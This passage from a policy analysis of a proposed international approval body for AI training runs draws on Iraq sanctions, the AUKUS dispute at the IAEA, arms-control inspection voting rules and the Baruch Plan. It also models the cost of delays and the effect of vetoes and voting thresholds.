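The Council adopted Resolution 1409 unanimously on 14 May 2002, although Syria expressed strong reservations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). Instead of requiring members' consent to each contract, the resolution introduced a Goods Review List of items that might have military uses. UN staff first checked that an application was complete. Experts from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, then compared the goods with the list. If they found no listed item, the secretariat approved the contract without giving committee members a chance to place a hold. Only contracts with listed items still went to the committee.

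Each step had a time limit. If a supplier did not provide missing information, the application became inactive after three months and could lapse after six. The UN Secretary-General's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002) found after four months that processing times were well within the limits. The committee also approved a "fast-track" list of 5,888 basic items, out of 5,991 proposed, that needed no expert review.

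The UN also applied the new test to the backlog. It returned some held applications to the governments that had submitted them, and by the end of 2002 the experts had reassessed 1,860 others. They found no listed items in 969 of these (52 per cent), and the UN office approved them. They still had questions about 753 (40 per cent). They had found listed items in 119 previously held applications, equal to about 6 per cent of the number reassessed.

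These results count against both sides. More than half of the reassessed contracts had been held up over goods, including medicines, water-treatment equipment and generators, that the Council did not think worth controlling once it had to write a list. But the experts, who had no stake in delaying Iraq's imports, also found two-fifths of the applications incomplete, so members who had complained about missing specifications were often right. Only a small share of the goods turned out to be listed, although the list was a political compromise and a member could have had honest worries about something it left out.

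The committee was still strict with the contracts that reached it. By the end of the year it had dealt with 74 that contained listed items and refused 53 of them, worth about $48 million. That was far less than the $5.4 billion backlog, and each refusal was a decision that the supplier could see and the other members could question.

A second stream of applications shows what happened without the reform. Goods bought outside the oil-for-food programme stayed under the old no-objection rule, and no independent expert looked at them. The UN Security Council reports that the committee handled 8,898 of these applications in 2002. It approved 43 per cent, placed holds on 9 per cent and blocked 47 per cent. The UN Secretary-General thought that leaving the technical judgement to members had produced "a considerable amount of unnecessary holds or blocks", which members rarely removed. The same governments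 treated trade with the same country very differently under the two procedures that year, though the reform may not account for the whole difference, because the two streams may have carried different goods and some of the outside applications were probably speculative.

After the backlog was cleared, a lack of money held up the goods instead. By the end of October 2002, Iraq had nearly $3 billion worth of approved contracts and no money to pay for them, because its oil exports had fallen by more than half since 2000. Iraq had caused part of the fall by suspending exports. Another cause was a dispute in the same committee, which was setting the price of Iraqi oil retroactively amid reports that Iraq was demanding illegal surcharges from buyers.

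On 30 December 2002 the Council also lengthened the list at the request of the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*. Russia and Syria abstained. A government that could no longer hold up one contract could still try to control a whole class of goods, but it needed the Council's agreement. The programme ended after the American-led invasion of 2003, so there was less than a year for weaknesses in the new procedure to appear.

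An AI approval body would not treat most applicants as the committee treated Iraq. The Council had created the committee to restrict Iraq, a defeated aggressor that had no seat on it and could not hold up American purchases in return. The United States and China would be better protected because they could threaten to retaliate, but laboratories in countries without a seat would be closer to the position of Iraq, or of the Russian and Chinese suppliers whose contracts became bargaining chips.

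### China and the AUKUS submarines

China has tried to slow a rival's project at the IAEA with much less success. In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans states like Australia from having nuclear weapons but not nuclear engines. Article 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets such a state use nuclear fuel in a submarine under a special arrangement. The arrangement suspends normal safeguards on the fuel while it is in use. No state had used the provision this way before.

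China wanted member states, rather than the secretariat, to decide how IAEA safeguards should apply to the AUKUS submarines. In November 2021 the agency's Board added an item on AUKUS to its agenda, and China's Foreign Ministry published a statement that the matter now went beyond the secretariat's mandate. Park's *China Opposes AUKUS Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* reports that Wang Qun, China's representative, asked for a special committee and said the three AUKUS countries should suspend their cooperation until it reached consensus. China repeated the demand in June 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says all IAEA member states must agree*. The agency had 175 members at the time, and requiring consensus among them would have let any one, including China, hold up the project indefinitely without voting against it.

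The Chinese government made a serious legal argument that Article 14 did not cover this case because Australia would receive the nuclear material from other countries instead of producing it. The Canberra Times' *China AUKUS clash over nuclear subs* reports that the IAEA and the AUKUS countries disagreed, and held that the NPT allows naval propulsion if the state makes the necessary arrangements with the agency. Australia added that its reactors would arrive as welded units and that it had no plant to turn their fuel into a bomb. A first case sets a precedent, so a government could reasonably want to discuss it more widely. That is a weaker reason to ask for cooperation to stop in the meantime, since the first submarines were many years away.

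Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, maintained that the Board had already authorised him to negotiate such arrangements. The AUKUS countries relied on this in September 2023 when they rejected a standing agenda item and any parallel "intergovernmental" process, in a statement reproduced in Security and Defence PLuS's *UK AUKUS Partners Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2023). China continued to call for intergovernmental discussions, and by the time the item had come up 11 times, Russia, Egypt, Algeria, Pakistan, Iran and Cuba had backed the call, according to the Global Times' *Chinese envoy calls for intergovernmental discussions to address AUKUS risks*. The Permanent Mission of China's *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that over 80 people attended a workshop China held at the agency's headquarters in April 2025 to promote its proposal.

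By September 2026 the AUKUS countries were complaining mostly about wasted time. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain called the agenda item "politically motivated" and said it added cost to the Board's work and had never enjoyed consensus. China says the Board created the item by consensus. Both claims could be true in a sense, because a government may let an item onto an agenda without a vote and still think it pointless. Britain promised that the Board would see the Australian arrangement once the secretariat had agreed it.

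There is little sign that China has delayed the submarines. China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026) treats the coming deployment of an American submarine, USS Colorado, as proof that the pact is moving ahead. That is weak evidence about the Article 14 talks, since an American vessel doesn't need an Australian inspection arrangement. The talks were still unfinished five years after the pact, and Chinese pressure may have made the secretariat more cautious. But Australia is not due to acquire its own submarines until the 2030s and 2040s, so the lack of an arrangement has not yet made it miss anything.

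An unofficial Australian inquiry concluded in November 2026 that the delivery schedule was "most likely" unachievable. Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026) reports that the inquiry's main objections concerned cost, sovereignty and involvement in American war planning, not the IAEA.

China failed mainly because work could continue while the Board debated. China needed other members' agreement to create a new process, whereas a single member of the Iraq committee could stop a contract by withholding its agreement. China is now using the same argument about South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines. On 18 November 2026 its ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that all member states should help decide how the IAEA monitors the submarines' fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate the safeguards, according to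 Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

The tactic would work far better in an approval process that keeps chips idle until every question is settled. A rival could argue that a laboratory's method was too new for the existing rules and ask for a special committee to study it. Frontier developers use new methods all the time, so a rival could often make this argument, and it would sometimes be correct.

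### What a lost month could cost in AI

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Suppose two developers are on this curve and one has to wait *d* months. When the rival's horizon is *H*, the delayed developer's horizon is what the rival's was *d* months earlier, *H* divided by 2^(*d*/3.6). If the rival's AI can do 24-hour tasks, the delayed developer's AI can do tasks of about 16 hours if the delay is two months, and between seven and eight hours if it is six months.

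The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days over the longer run. The table gives the resulting ratio of the rival's horizon to the delayed developer's at each pace.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 135 days | Every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
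| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

Even at the fastest of these rates, a two-week review would mean a loss of less than 10 per cent, so the danger comes mainly from delays that last months. A six-month delay does the same damage to the applicant's position whether the reviewer is honest or hostile.

The calculation assumes that the rival keeps training. If the approval process covers both countries and the applicant retaliates with holds of its own, both are delayed, and they lose ground only to developers outside the agreement. The full factor applies when the rival has just finished a large run, has an easier path to approval or trains in secret.

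The factor of 3.2 also assumes that the delayed developer makes no progress while it waits, which is unlikely. Its staff can improve their data and methods, run experiments too small to need approval, and find better uses for models they already have. If this keeps progress going at half the usual pace, a six-month wait sets the developer back three months, and the factor falls to 1.8. Rules that also cover fine-tuning and small experiments would leave the developer fewer ways to make progress during the wait.

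On the other hand, a head start may grow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR finding that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. If so, the developer that trains first also gets the better AI research assistant first, and the other could fall further behind even after its own training run begins. It is uncertain how much weight to give this finding, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

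The trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth in a year. The estimate of the pace looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times behind it and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. With an error of that size, growth over a six-month delay would be between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

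It is much less clear what a factor of three is worth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Equal factors also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

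*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecasts gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. If his figures are typical, a developer that lost six months would be well behind on METR's tests but less far behind in its everyday work. A government deciding whether to join an approval body would probably plan for the larger loss, because it could not be sure which measure would matter in a military or economic contest.

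## How voting rules decide who can block whom

A six-month delay could do serious harm to a developer, and how easily a rival could cause one depends largely on how many governments would have to agree to it. A rival with a veto could do it alone, but a rival without one might have to persuade two-thirds of a council. Simple arithmetic shows how much a given rule protects an applicant and how much that protection reduces safety, since a rule that makes it harder to block a sound run also makes it harder to block a dangerous one.

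### How many votes it takes to block a run

Suppose an approval body has *n* votes and a training run needs *k* of them. Opponents must withhold at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block the run. On a council of 15 that requires ten votes, it takes six governments to block a run, because five holdouts would still leave the ten votes needed to approve it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how states might vote on rules built into AI chips. They write that a major state would need at least *n* − *k* votes to block new rules alone, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a rule. The correct minimum is one vote higher. In a body with 100 votes that needs 70 to act, a government that accepted 30 votes because of this formula would have no veto, since the other 70 votes could pass anything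 without it. It would need 31 votes to block a rule. This slip doesn't affect the rest of their argument.

It also matters whether the rule counts all members or only those who vote. Abstentions have no effect under a rule like the IAEA Board's, but they work as no votes if the rule counts all members. In late 2023 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, passed its budget by 98 votes to eight, according to FDD (2024). FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours a tougher line on Russia. The OPCW has 193 members, so passing the budget by two-thirds of all members would have taken 129 votes, 31 more than it received.

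### What each extra veto costs

If *m* governments each have a veto, and each independently objects to a sound application for political reasons with probability *q*, the application passes with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. When *q* is 10 per cent, 81 per cent of sound applications pass if two governments have vetoes, and 59 per cent pass if five do.

A government with a veto is in a better position than these figures suggest, because it will not object to its own laboratories. Under the MIRI draft, only the American signature would be in doubt for a Chinese laboratory, so at the same rate 90 per cent of its sound applications would pass. A French laboratory would need both signatures, and 81 per cent of its sound applications would pass. A laboratory that made four sound applications in a year would have all four approved 66 per cent of the time if it were Chinese and 43 per cent of the time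 if it were French.

Vetoes also stop dangerous runs, which is the reason to have an approval process. Suppose each government would object to 70 per cent of dangerous runs, again independently of the others.

| Governments with a veto | Sound runs approved | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Adding a second veto stops another 21 of every 100 dangerous runs and blocks nine more of every 100 sound ones. Going from two vetoes to five stops only about nine more dangerous runs but blocks 22 more sound ones. On these numbers, the first few vetoes provide most of the safety benefit, although a government that thought a single dangerous run could be catastrophic might still want all five.

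Scher and colleagues start with only two governments on their Executive Council for a similar reason. They argue that the agreement can adapt fastest if few parties have to consent to changes. If each government that later joined the Council demanded its own inspector with a right to refuse, the process would move down the table.

### Why objections come in groups

Real governments do not decide independently. Allies tend to object to the same applications, so their combined vetoes block fewer of them. If five governments each objected to 10 per cent of sound applications and always chose the same ones, 90 per cent would pass, as if there were only one veto. Rivals tend to object to different applications, so their combined vetoes block more. If no two of the five ever objected to the same application, only 50 per cent of sound applications would pass. The 59 per cent figure, which assumes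 independent decisions, lies between these extremes.

Objections would also cluster by applicant and over time. A government that objects to 10 per cent of applications on average might object to almost none from its allies and nearly half of those from its main rival. Or it might approve everything for nine years and then refuse everything for one year during a crisis. Retaliation would add to the refusals, since a government whose application had just failed would be more likely to refuse the next one from the other side. The process would therefore be least reliable when relations were bad, which is probably when applicants would most fear falling behind.

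Under majority voting, blocking is more likely when allies object together. Suppose a run needs the votes of two-thirds of a 35-member council, or 24 members, so 12 governments can block it. If each member independently withheld its vote on 10 per cent of sound applications, only about one sound application in 11,000 would be blocked. If 12 governments always followed one leader, and that leader objected to 10 per cent of sound applications, the bloc would stop 10 per cent of them.

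The OPCW offers some evidence of such blocs. FDD (2021) classified 27 member states as actively siding with Russia in votes and another 38 as frequently abstaining. It complained that the abstentions made it harder to reach a two-thirds majority on the OPCW's 41-seat Executive Council. But states can also vote together because they agree. FDD calls the eight states that opposed the 2023 budget (Belarus, Bolivia, Brazil, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Uzbekistan) the Russian bloc, though Brazil is hard to describe as a follower of Moscow. FDD also campaigns against Russia, so it may mistake shared opinions for loyalty.

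### Reversing the default

The body could instead let a run go ahead unless members voted to stop it. If stopping a run required two-thirds of all members on the same council of 35, a rival would need 24 votes, and any 12 governments that refused to join it would protect the applicant. The 23 votes against Iran on the IAEA Board in September 2026 would have fallen one short.

The same 12 governments could also allow a dangerous training run to go ahead without having to defend it, simply by abstaining or staying away from the vote. Some might do so out of loyalty, and others because the applicant had promised them access to the finished model.

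| Rule on a council of 35 | Fewest governments that can block a sound run | Fewest that can carry a dangerous run through |
|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 1 | 35 |
| Three-quarters must approve | 9 | 27 |
| Two-thirds must approve | 12 | 24 |
| A majority must approve | 18 | 18 |
| Two-thirds must vote to stop | 24 | 12 |
| Three-quarters must vote to stop | 27 | 9 |
| All must vote to stop | 35 | 1 |

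In every row, the number of votes needed to block a run and the number needed to approve it add up to 36, one more than the number of seats. Changing the threshold so that a rival needs one more vote to block a sound run therefore means that a reckless applicant needs one fewer to get a dangerous run approved. No threshold can reduce both dangers at once, which would take voters who judge the evidence better or care less about who the applicant is.

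Whether applicants should have to win votes for approval, or objectors should have to win votes to block, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a dangerous run would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a sound one. A reviewer who wanted to minimise total harm would then refuse any run with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. That favours making applicants win the votes, at least for the largest runs. If the worst likely result of a bad approval were a model that its developer could withdraw, making objectors win them would make more sense.

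Governments would probably disagree about the voting rule even if they agreed on the risks. A wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval endangers everyone. A country with large laboratories and many rivals therefore has reason to prefer a rule that lets training runs go ahead unless enough members object. A country with no laboratories loses little when the council refuses a run, so it may prefer that the council refuse too many rather than too few.

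The default also affects how much abstentions matter. Suppose 14 members support a run, six oppose it and 15 abstain. If the run needs the support of two-thirds of all members, it fails by ten votes. If it needs two-thirds of those voting yes or no, it passes with 70 per cent. If stopping it takes two-thirds of all members, it goes ahead, because its opponents are 18 votes short. Many governments would want to stay out of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, so their abstentions could easily decide the outcome.

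A simple model shows how the default affects applicants with different numbers of friends. Some of the 35 governments always support the applicant, some always oppose it, and each of the rest independently judges a run correctly four times out of five. The first figure in each cell is the share of sound runs that the council blocks, and the second is the share of dangerous runs that it lets through.

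| Applicant's position | 24 votes to approve | 18 votes to approve | 24 votes to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 supporters, 8 opponents | 54%; under 0.1% | 0.2%; 0.2% | under 0.1%; 54% |
| 4 supporters, 14 opponents | 100%; 0% | 45%; under 0.1% | under 0.1%; 1% |
| 14 supporters, 4 opponents | 1%; under 0.1% | under 0.1%; 45% | 0%; 100% |

A simple majority works very well when an applicant has as many supporters as opponents, because their votes cancel out and the neutral governments decide. For an applicant with few supporters, requiring 24 votes to stop a run works almost perfectly. Its opponents cannot block a sound run alone, but they supply more than half the votes needed to stop a dangerous one. For an applicant with 14 supporters, the same rule could never stop a run, because only 21 governments could vote against it. Requiring 24 votes to approve a run works well for this applicant,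 but the one with few supporters could never get a run approved. Equal treatment requires the same rule for every applicant, so the council would have to decide which kind of applicant worried it more.

The model makes majority voting look better than it would be in one respect. Neutral governments would mostly rely on the same report from the secretariat, so if it were wrong, they would tend to make the same mistake.

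The applicant with 14 supporters is plausible. If a council of 35 reflected FDD's classification of OPCW members, Russia could expect about five supporters and seven habitual abstainers. Together they would be just enough to defeat a two-thirds vote to stop a Russian run. The United States and China each have more to offer undecided governments than Russia does.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

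Arms control negotiators have faced a similar choice about inspections and have used both defaults. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets the inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The council has 41 seats, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and 11 governments can prevent that by withholding theirs. The OPCW normally requires only a two-thirds majority for important decisions.

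The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. If it later finds that a government abused the right to request inspections, it considers whether that government should bear some of the cost. The convention therefore discourages harassment through the risk of a later penalty as well as by making inspections hard to start.

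Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a government that wants an inspection needs at least 30 votes from the 51-member Executive Council, which has 96 hours to decide on the request, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection by withholding their votes.

Once an inspection has started, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all members, 26 votes, tells them to stop. The 22 governments that could have prevented the inspection would need four more votes to end it. Drilling for evidence requires another majority vote in favour. If the inspectors recommend finishing early, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the council disagree.

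Neither treaty lets the government requesting an inspection or the one under suspicion vote on it. Where a decision requires a fixed number of votes, this hurts only the side that has to collect them. In a CTBT vote, the accuser loses a certain yes, while the suspected state loses nothing, because a missing vote counts the same as a no. Similarly, if an AI body required a fixed number of votes to approve an application, barring a hostile rival from voting would not help the applicant unless the body also lowered that number.

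Negotiators fought hard in 1996 over the CTBT's rule for approving inspections. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the United States wanted a "red light" procedure, under which inspectors would go unless a majority of the council objected, because it believed that waiting for approval would lead to political manoeuvring while evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, among others, feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites. They wanted a "green light" procedure, under which two-thirds or three-quarters of the council would have to agree first.

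The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed that an inspection should go ahead only if a simple majority approved it, which would have been 26 votes. China argued that an inspection was a matter of substance and so should need two-thirds, or 34 votes. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths. The United States held out until August, when China's ambassador made clear that his country could not sign without a concession, and the two sides settled on 30. Thirty is exactly halfway between 26 and 34, which suggests that it came from bargaining more than from any calculation of how often governments would abuse the right to request inspections.

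One of the more inventive rejected proposals came from Australia, which suggested that the default should depend on the evidence. If the treaty's own monitoring stations had detected a suspicious event, inspectors would go unless two-thirds of the council objected. If the accuser relied only on its own intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve the inspection first. Under a similar rule for AI, a bad result in a test run by the secretariat could halt a training run unless members voted to let it continue, while an allegation based on a rival's intelligence would have no effect unless two-thirds found it convincing. An applicant would then depend less on its allies' votes, though the rule would only work if governments trusted the secretariat's tests. The United States rejected attempts to give intelligence less weight in the CTBT because its military and intelligence agencies wanted a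 clear right to use their own intelligence.

The inspection rules do not carry over directly to training runs, because letting an inspection proceed by default benefits those looking for violations, while letting a training run proceed by default benefits the developer. A state that fears interference should therefore want a green light for inspections, which would need votes to go ahead, and a red light for its own training runs, which would go ahead unless voted down. In both cases its rivals would have to gather the votes. If China reasoned about AI as it did about nuclear testing, it would probably want a high bar for stopping a run. The United States wanted quick inspections in 1996, but it now has leading AI laboratories to protect and might well want a high bar too.

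The CTBT's change of default would also be awkward for AI training. It would protect a developer that had spent heavily on chips and electricity from having a small group halt its run halfway through. But signs of danger may appear only as the model becomes more capable, so the middle of a run could be the worst time to make stopping harder.

Little is known about how either rule works in practice. No government requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. This may be because the threat of an inspection was enough, or because states feared retaliation or an embarrassing failure to find anything. The CTBT has not entered into force, and inspections under it cannot begin until it does, according to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect.

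### Who gets a seat

All these calculations assume that a great power can vote, but it may not have a seat. In 2023 Russia lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time in the organisation's 26-year history, according to FDD's *Ukraine Defeats Russia in Historic OPCW Election* (2023). Kohanets, in *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028*, reports that Russia has since failed twice more to win a seat. An unpopular great power that lost its seat on a similarly elected AI council would have to rely entirely on other states to protect its applications.

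Negotiators could guarantee seats for leading AI states, but a seat gives a government only one vote. They could give those states more influence by weighting the votes or requiring separate majorities from different groups.

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights members' votes mainly by the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions require 85 per cent, so it can block them alone, although no rule grants it a veto by name. An AI body could weight votes by computing power, population or contributions to the budget. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even some large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

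A government's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose that three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and that a decision needs 51. The largest member can block anything, because the other two have only 50 votes between them. To pass a decision, it needs the support of either one, so the member with a single vote has as much influence as the one with 49. Weights based on computing power would also go out of date as countries built data centres, and a government would resist any revision that took away its ability to block.

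**Separate majorities.** The body could divide its members into groups and require a majority in each, as the council that licenses deep-sea mining does for some decisions. Suppose the 35 seats went to five states with frontier laboratories, six that supply chips and equipment, and 24 others. A run would need three votes in the first group, four in the second and 13 in the third. It could fail with 32 governments in favor if three laboratory states or three suppliers withheld their votes. This rule would protect each group from the others, but it wouldn't protect the United States and China from each other, because both would be in the first group.

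If the same groups had to agree before the body could stop a run, three laboratory states could instead protect any run, including their own. They might share an interest in doing so if each expected to apply soon.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that weaker countries could gain some influence by acting together as a single approver alongside the major powers. The bloc would have a veto, but no small state could use it alone. The members would still need a rule for deciding when to use it. If 150 states voted on whether to approve each run by simple majority, for instance, a major power that wanted to stop a rival's run would have to persuade 75 of them not to support it.

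### Would major powers insist on a veto?

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a veto in practice, whatever the formal voting system, because they see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. A state without enough votes to block new rules alone risks others combining against it. In their example, a majority slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either because of a political quarrel or to make a leading developer share its technology. The rule could apply to everyone on paper and still hurt only one state.

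That argument is about changing the rules, where a veto has a different effect than in decisions on training runs. If new restrictions need everyone's consent, the government most willing to take risks can keep the rules loose, a drawback that Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. But the most cautious or most hostile government can block a training run if each run needs everyone's consent. A state could therefore want a veto over new restrictions and oppose giving its rivals a veto over runs. Its rivals would probably ask for the same terms, which could make a deal possible if every state cared more about its own freedom than about stopping the others.

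They also consider the opposite view, that a veto for every major power might be good. AI development would then need the consent of all the main powers, which they think may be justified if its consequences are global and potentially existential. On this view, a blocked run is not necessarily a failure of the system, even if the government that blocked it had selfish reasons, such as a well-founded fear that its rival would use the finished model against it.

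This defence of the veto would be easier to accept if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, because hospitals and businesses could then keep using existing models while governments argued about new ones. But a rival's veto could still shut a state out of frontier research indefinitely, which Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to find unacceptable.

Supermajority rules have the advantage of letting most of the world restrain a single state that is becoming too powerful. A government might agree to such a rule if it could not tell whether it would later be the restrained state or one of the states worried about it. Few governments are that uncertain now. The United States and China both have good reason to expect to be among the first targets, while most other governments can be fairly sure they would not be.

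Governments that all want a veto still need to decide what happens when they fail to agree. In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, each set of rules lasts for a limited time, perhaps three months, and chips lock if no new set replaces it. A government with a veto could then threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it got its way. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, so that a veto could block changes without locking the chips. With only three approvers, however, a majority is two, and any two could refuse an extension until the third gave in.

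## Two licensing bodies that a great power refused: atomic energy in 1946 and seabed mining since 1982

Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on being able to block decisions they dislike, and two earlier cases fit. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for an international body that would own or license atomic industry. In 1982 the United States refused to sign a UN treaty that would create a body to license deep-seabed mining. Each government feared that an unfriendly majority would run the body. The atomic talks soon failed, but in 1994 negotiators rewrote the seabed rules, largely to satisfy the United States, which makes the seabed case a rare test of whether procedural safeguards can persuade a suspicious great power to join.

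### The Atomic Development Authority

When the UN created its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Commission's 12 members were supposed to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the industry from mining onwards.

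Baruch thought nobody would trust a treaty that only outlawed the bomb. He wanted to bar national governments from the most dangerous work altogether. This would also make cheating easier to spot, because only the Authority could lawfully run certain plants, and any government seen running one would be breaking the rules.

| Activity | The Authority's role |
|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium supplies | Survey them and bring them under its control |
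| Plants making dangerous quantities of bomb material | Manage the plants and own what they produced |
| Research on atomic explosives | Hold the sole right to do it |
| Other research, small reactors, medical tracers and some power production | License nations and their citizens to do it |

The Authority would judge which activities were dangerous, and Baruch wanted regular reviews of the dividing line as science advanced. The Authority might therefore license a country's reactor and decide a few years later to run it itself. The plan went further than an approval process for AI training runs, and its nearest equivalent in AI would be a single international laboratory with a monopoly on frontier training.

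Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The offences would include interfering with the Authority's work, seizing one of its plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, notes that Baruch had added the threat of sanctions to an earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

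A Soviet veto over punishment would not have protected licence applications, because the Security Council would not have handled them. The Authority would have decided them by majority vote without answering to the Council, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). Moscow therefore could not have vetoed the refusal of a licence for a Soviet plant or the punishment for opening the plant anyway.

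### Gromyko's objection

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch five days later with a counter-proposal for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed it in a telegram to Washington. The proposal reversed the American order, in which the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. On 24 July Gromyko told a closed UN meeting that his government would not accept the American plan.

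Gromyko explained the fear about industry most fully in a speech to the Security Council on 5 March 1947, which the Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). He said that the majority in the control body might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill, so the Soviet Union could not hand over "the fate of its national economy". He also objected to unlimited access for inspectors, and argued that unlimited control of atomic energy would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs.

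Gromyko wanted the Security Council alone to punish violations, which would have kept the Soviet veto. He pointed out that Roosevelt and Churchill had helped establish the veto, and asked what hope there was for cooperation among the great powers if some of them already doubted it.

The Commission's vote supported his forecast about majorities. At the end of 1946 it adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. If the Authority had had the same 12 members, those ten could have refused a Soviet plant even under a rule requiring a three-quarters majority (nine votes). The Soviet Union and Poland could have blocked a decision together only if the rule had required at least 11 votes.

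The vote is much weaker evidence that the other ten would have treated Soviet factories unfairly. They were voting on a general plan to control a weapon that had destroyed two cities the year before, and most of them had no bomb. But Gromyko had a case even without proving bad intentions, because the voting made it fairly clear that his government would depend on the goodwill of states it did not trust.

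### The American reply

Baruch had already answered part of the complaint in his speech. He promised "as little interference as may be with the economic plans" of member countries once controls were in place. The Authority would hire staff from many countries, choosing them for their competence. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country held them all. He also stressed that he wanted to limit the veto only in this field.

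These assurances left the majority with wide discretion. Baruch promised "reasonable licensing arrangements" but did not say how the Authority would vote on a licence, on what grounds it could refuse one, or where an applicant could appeal. To spread the plants around the world, someone would also have to decide how many each country got. A government that hoped to use atomic power to rebuild after the war could reasonably see this as a decision about its economy as well as about safety.

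The Soviet counter-proposal asked for at least as much trust in return, since the United States would have given up its only advantage in exchange for a ban that nobody could yet check. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history of the atomic bomb programme, Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while it was rapidly sending its own soldiers home, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

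### Moscow's own bomb

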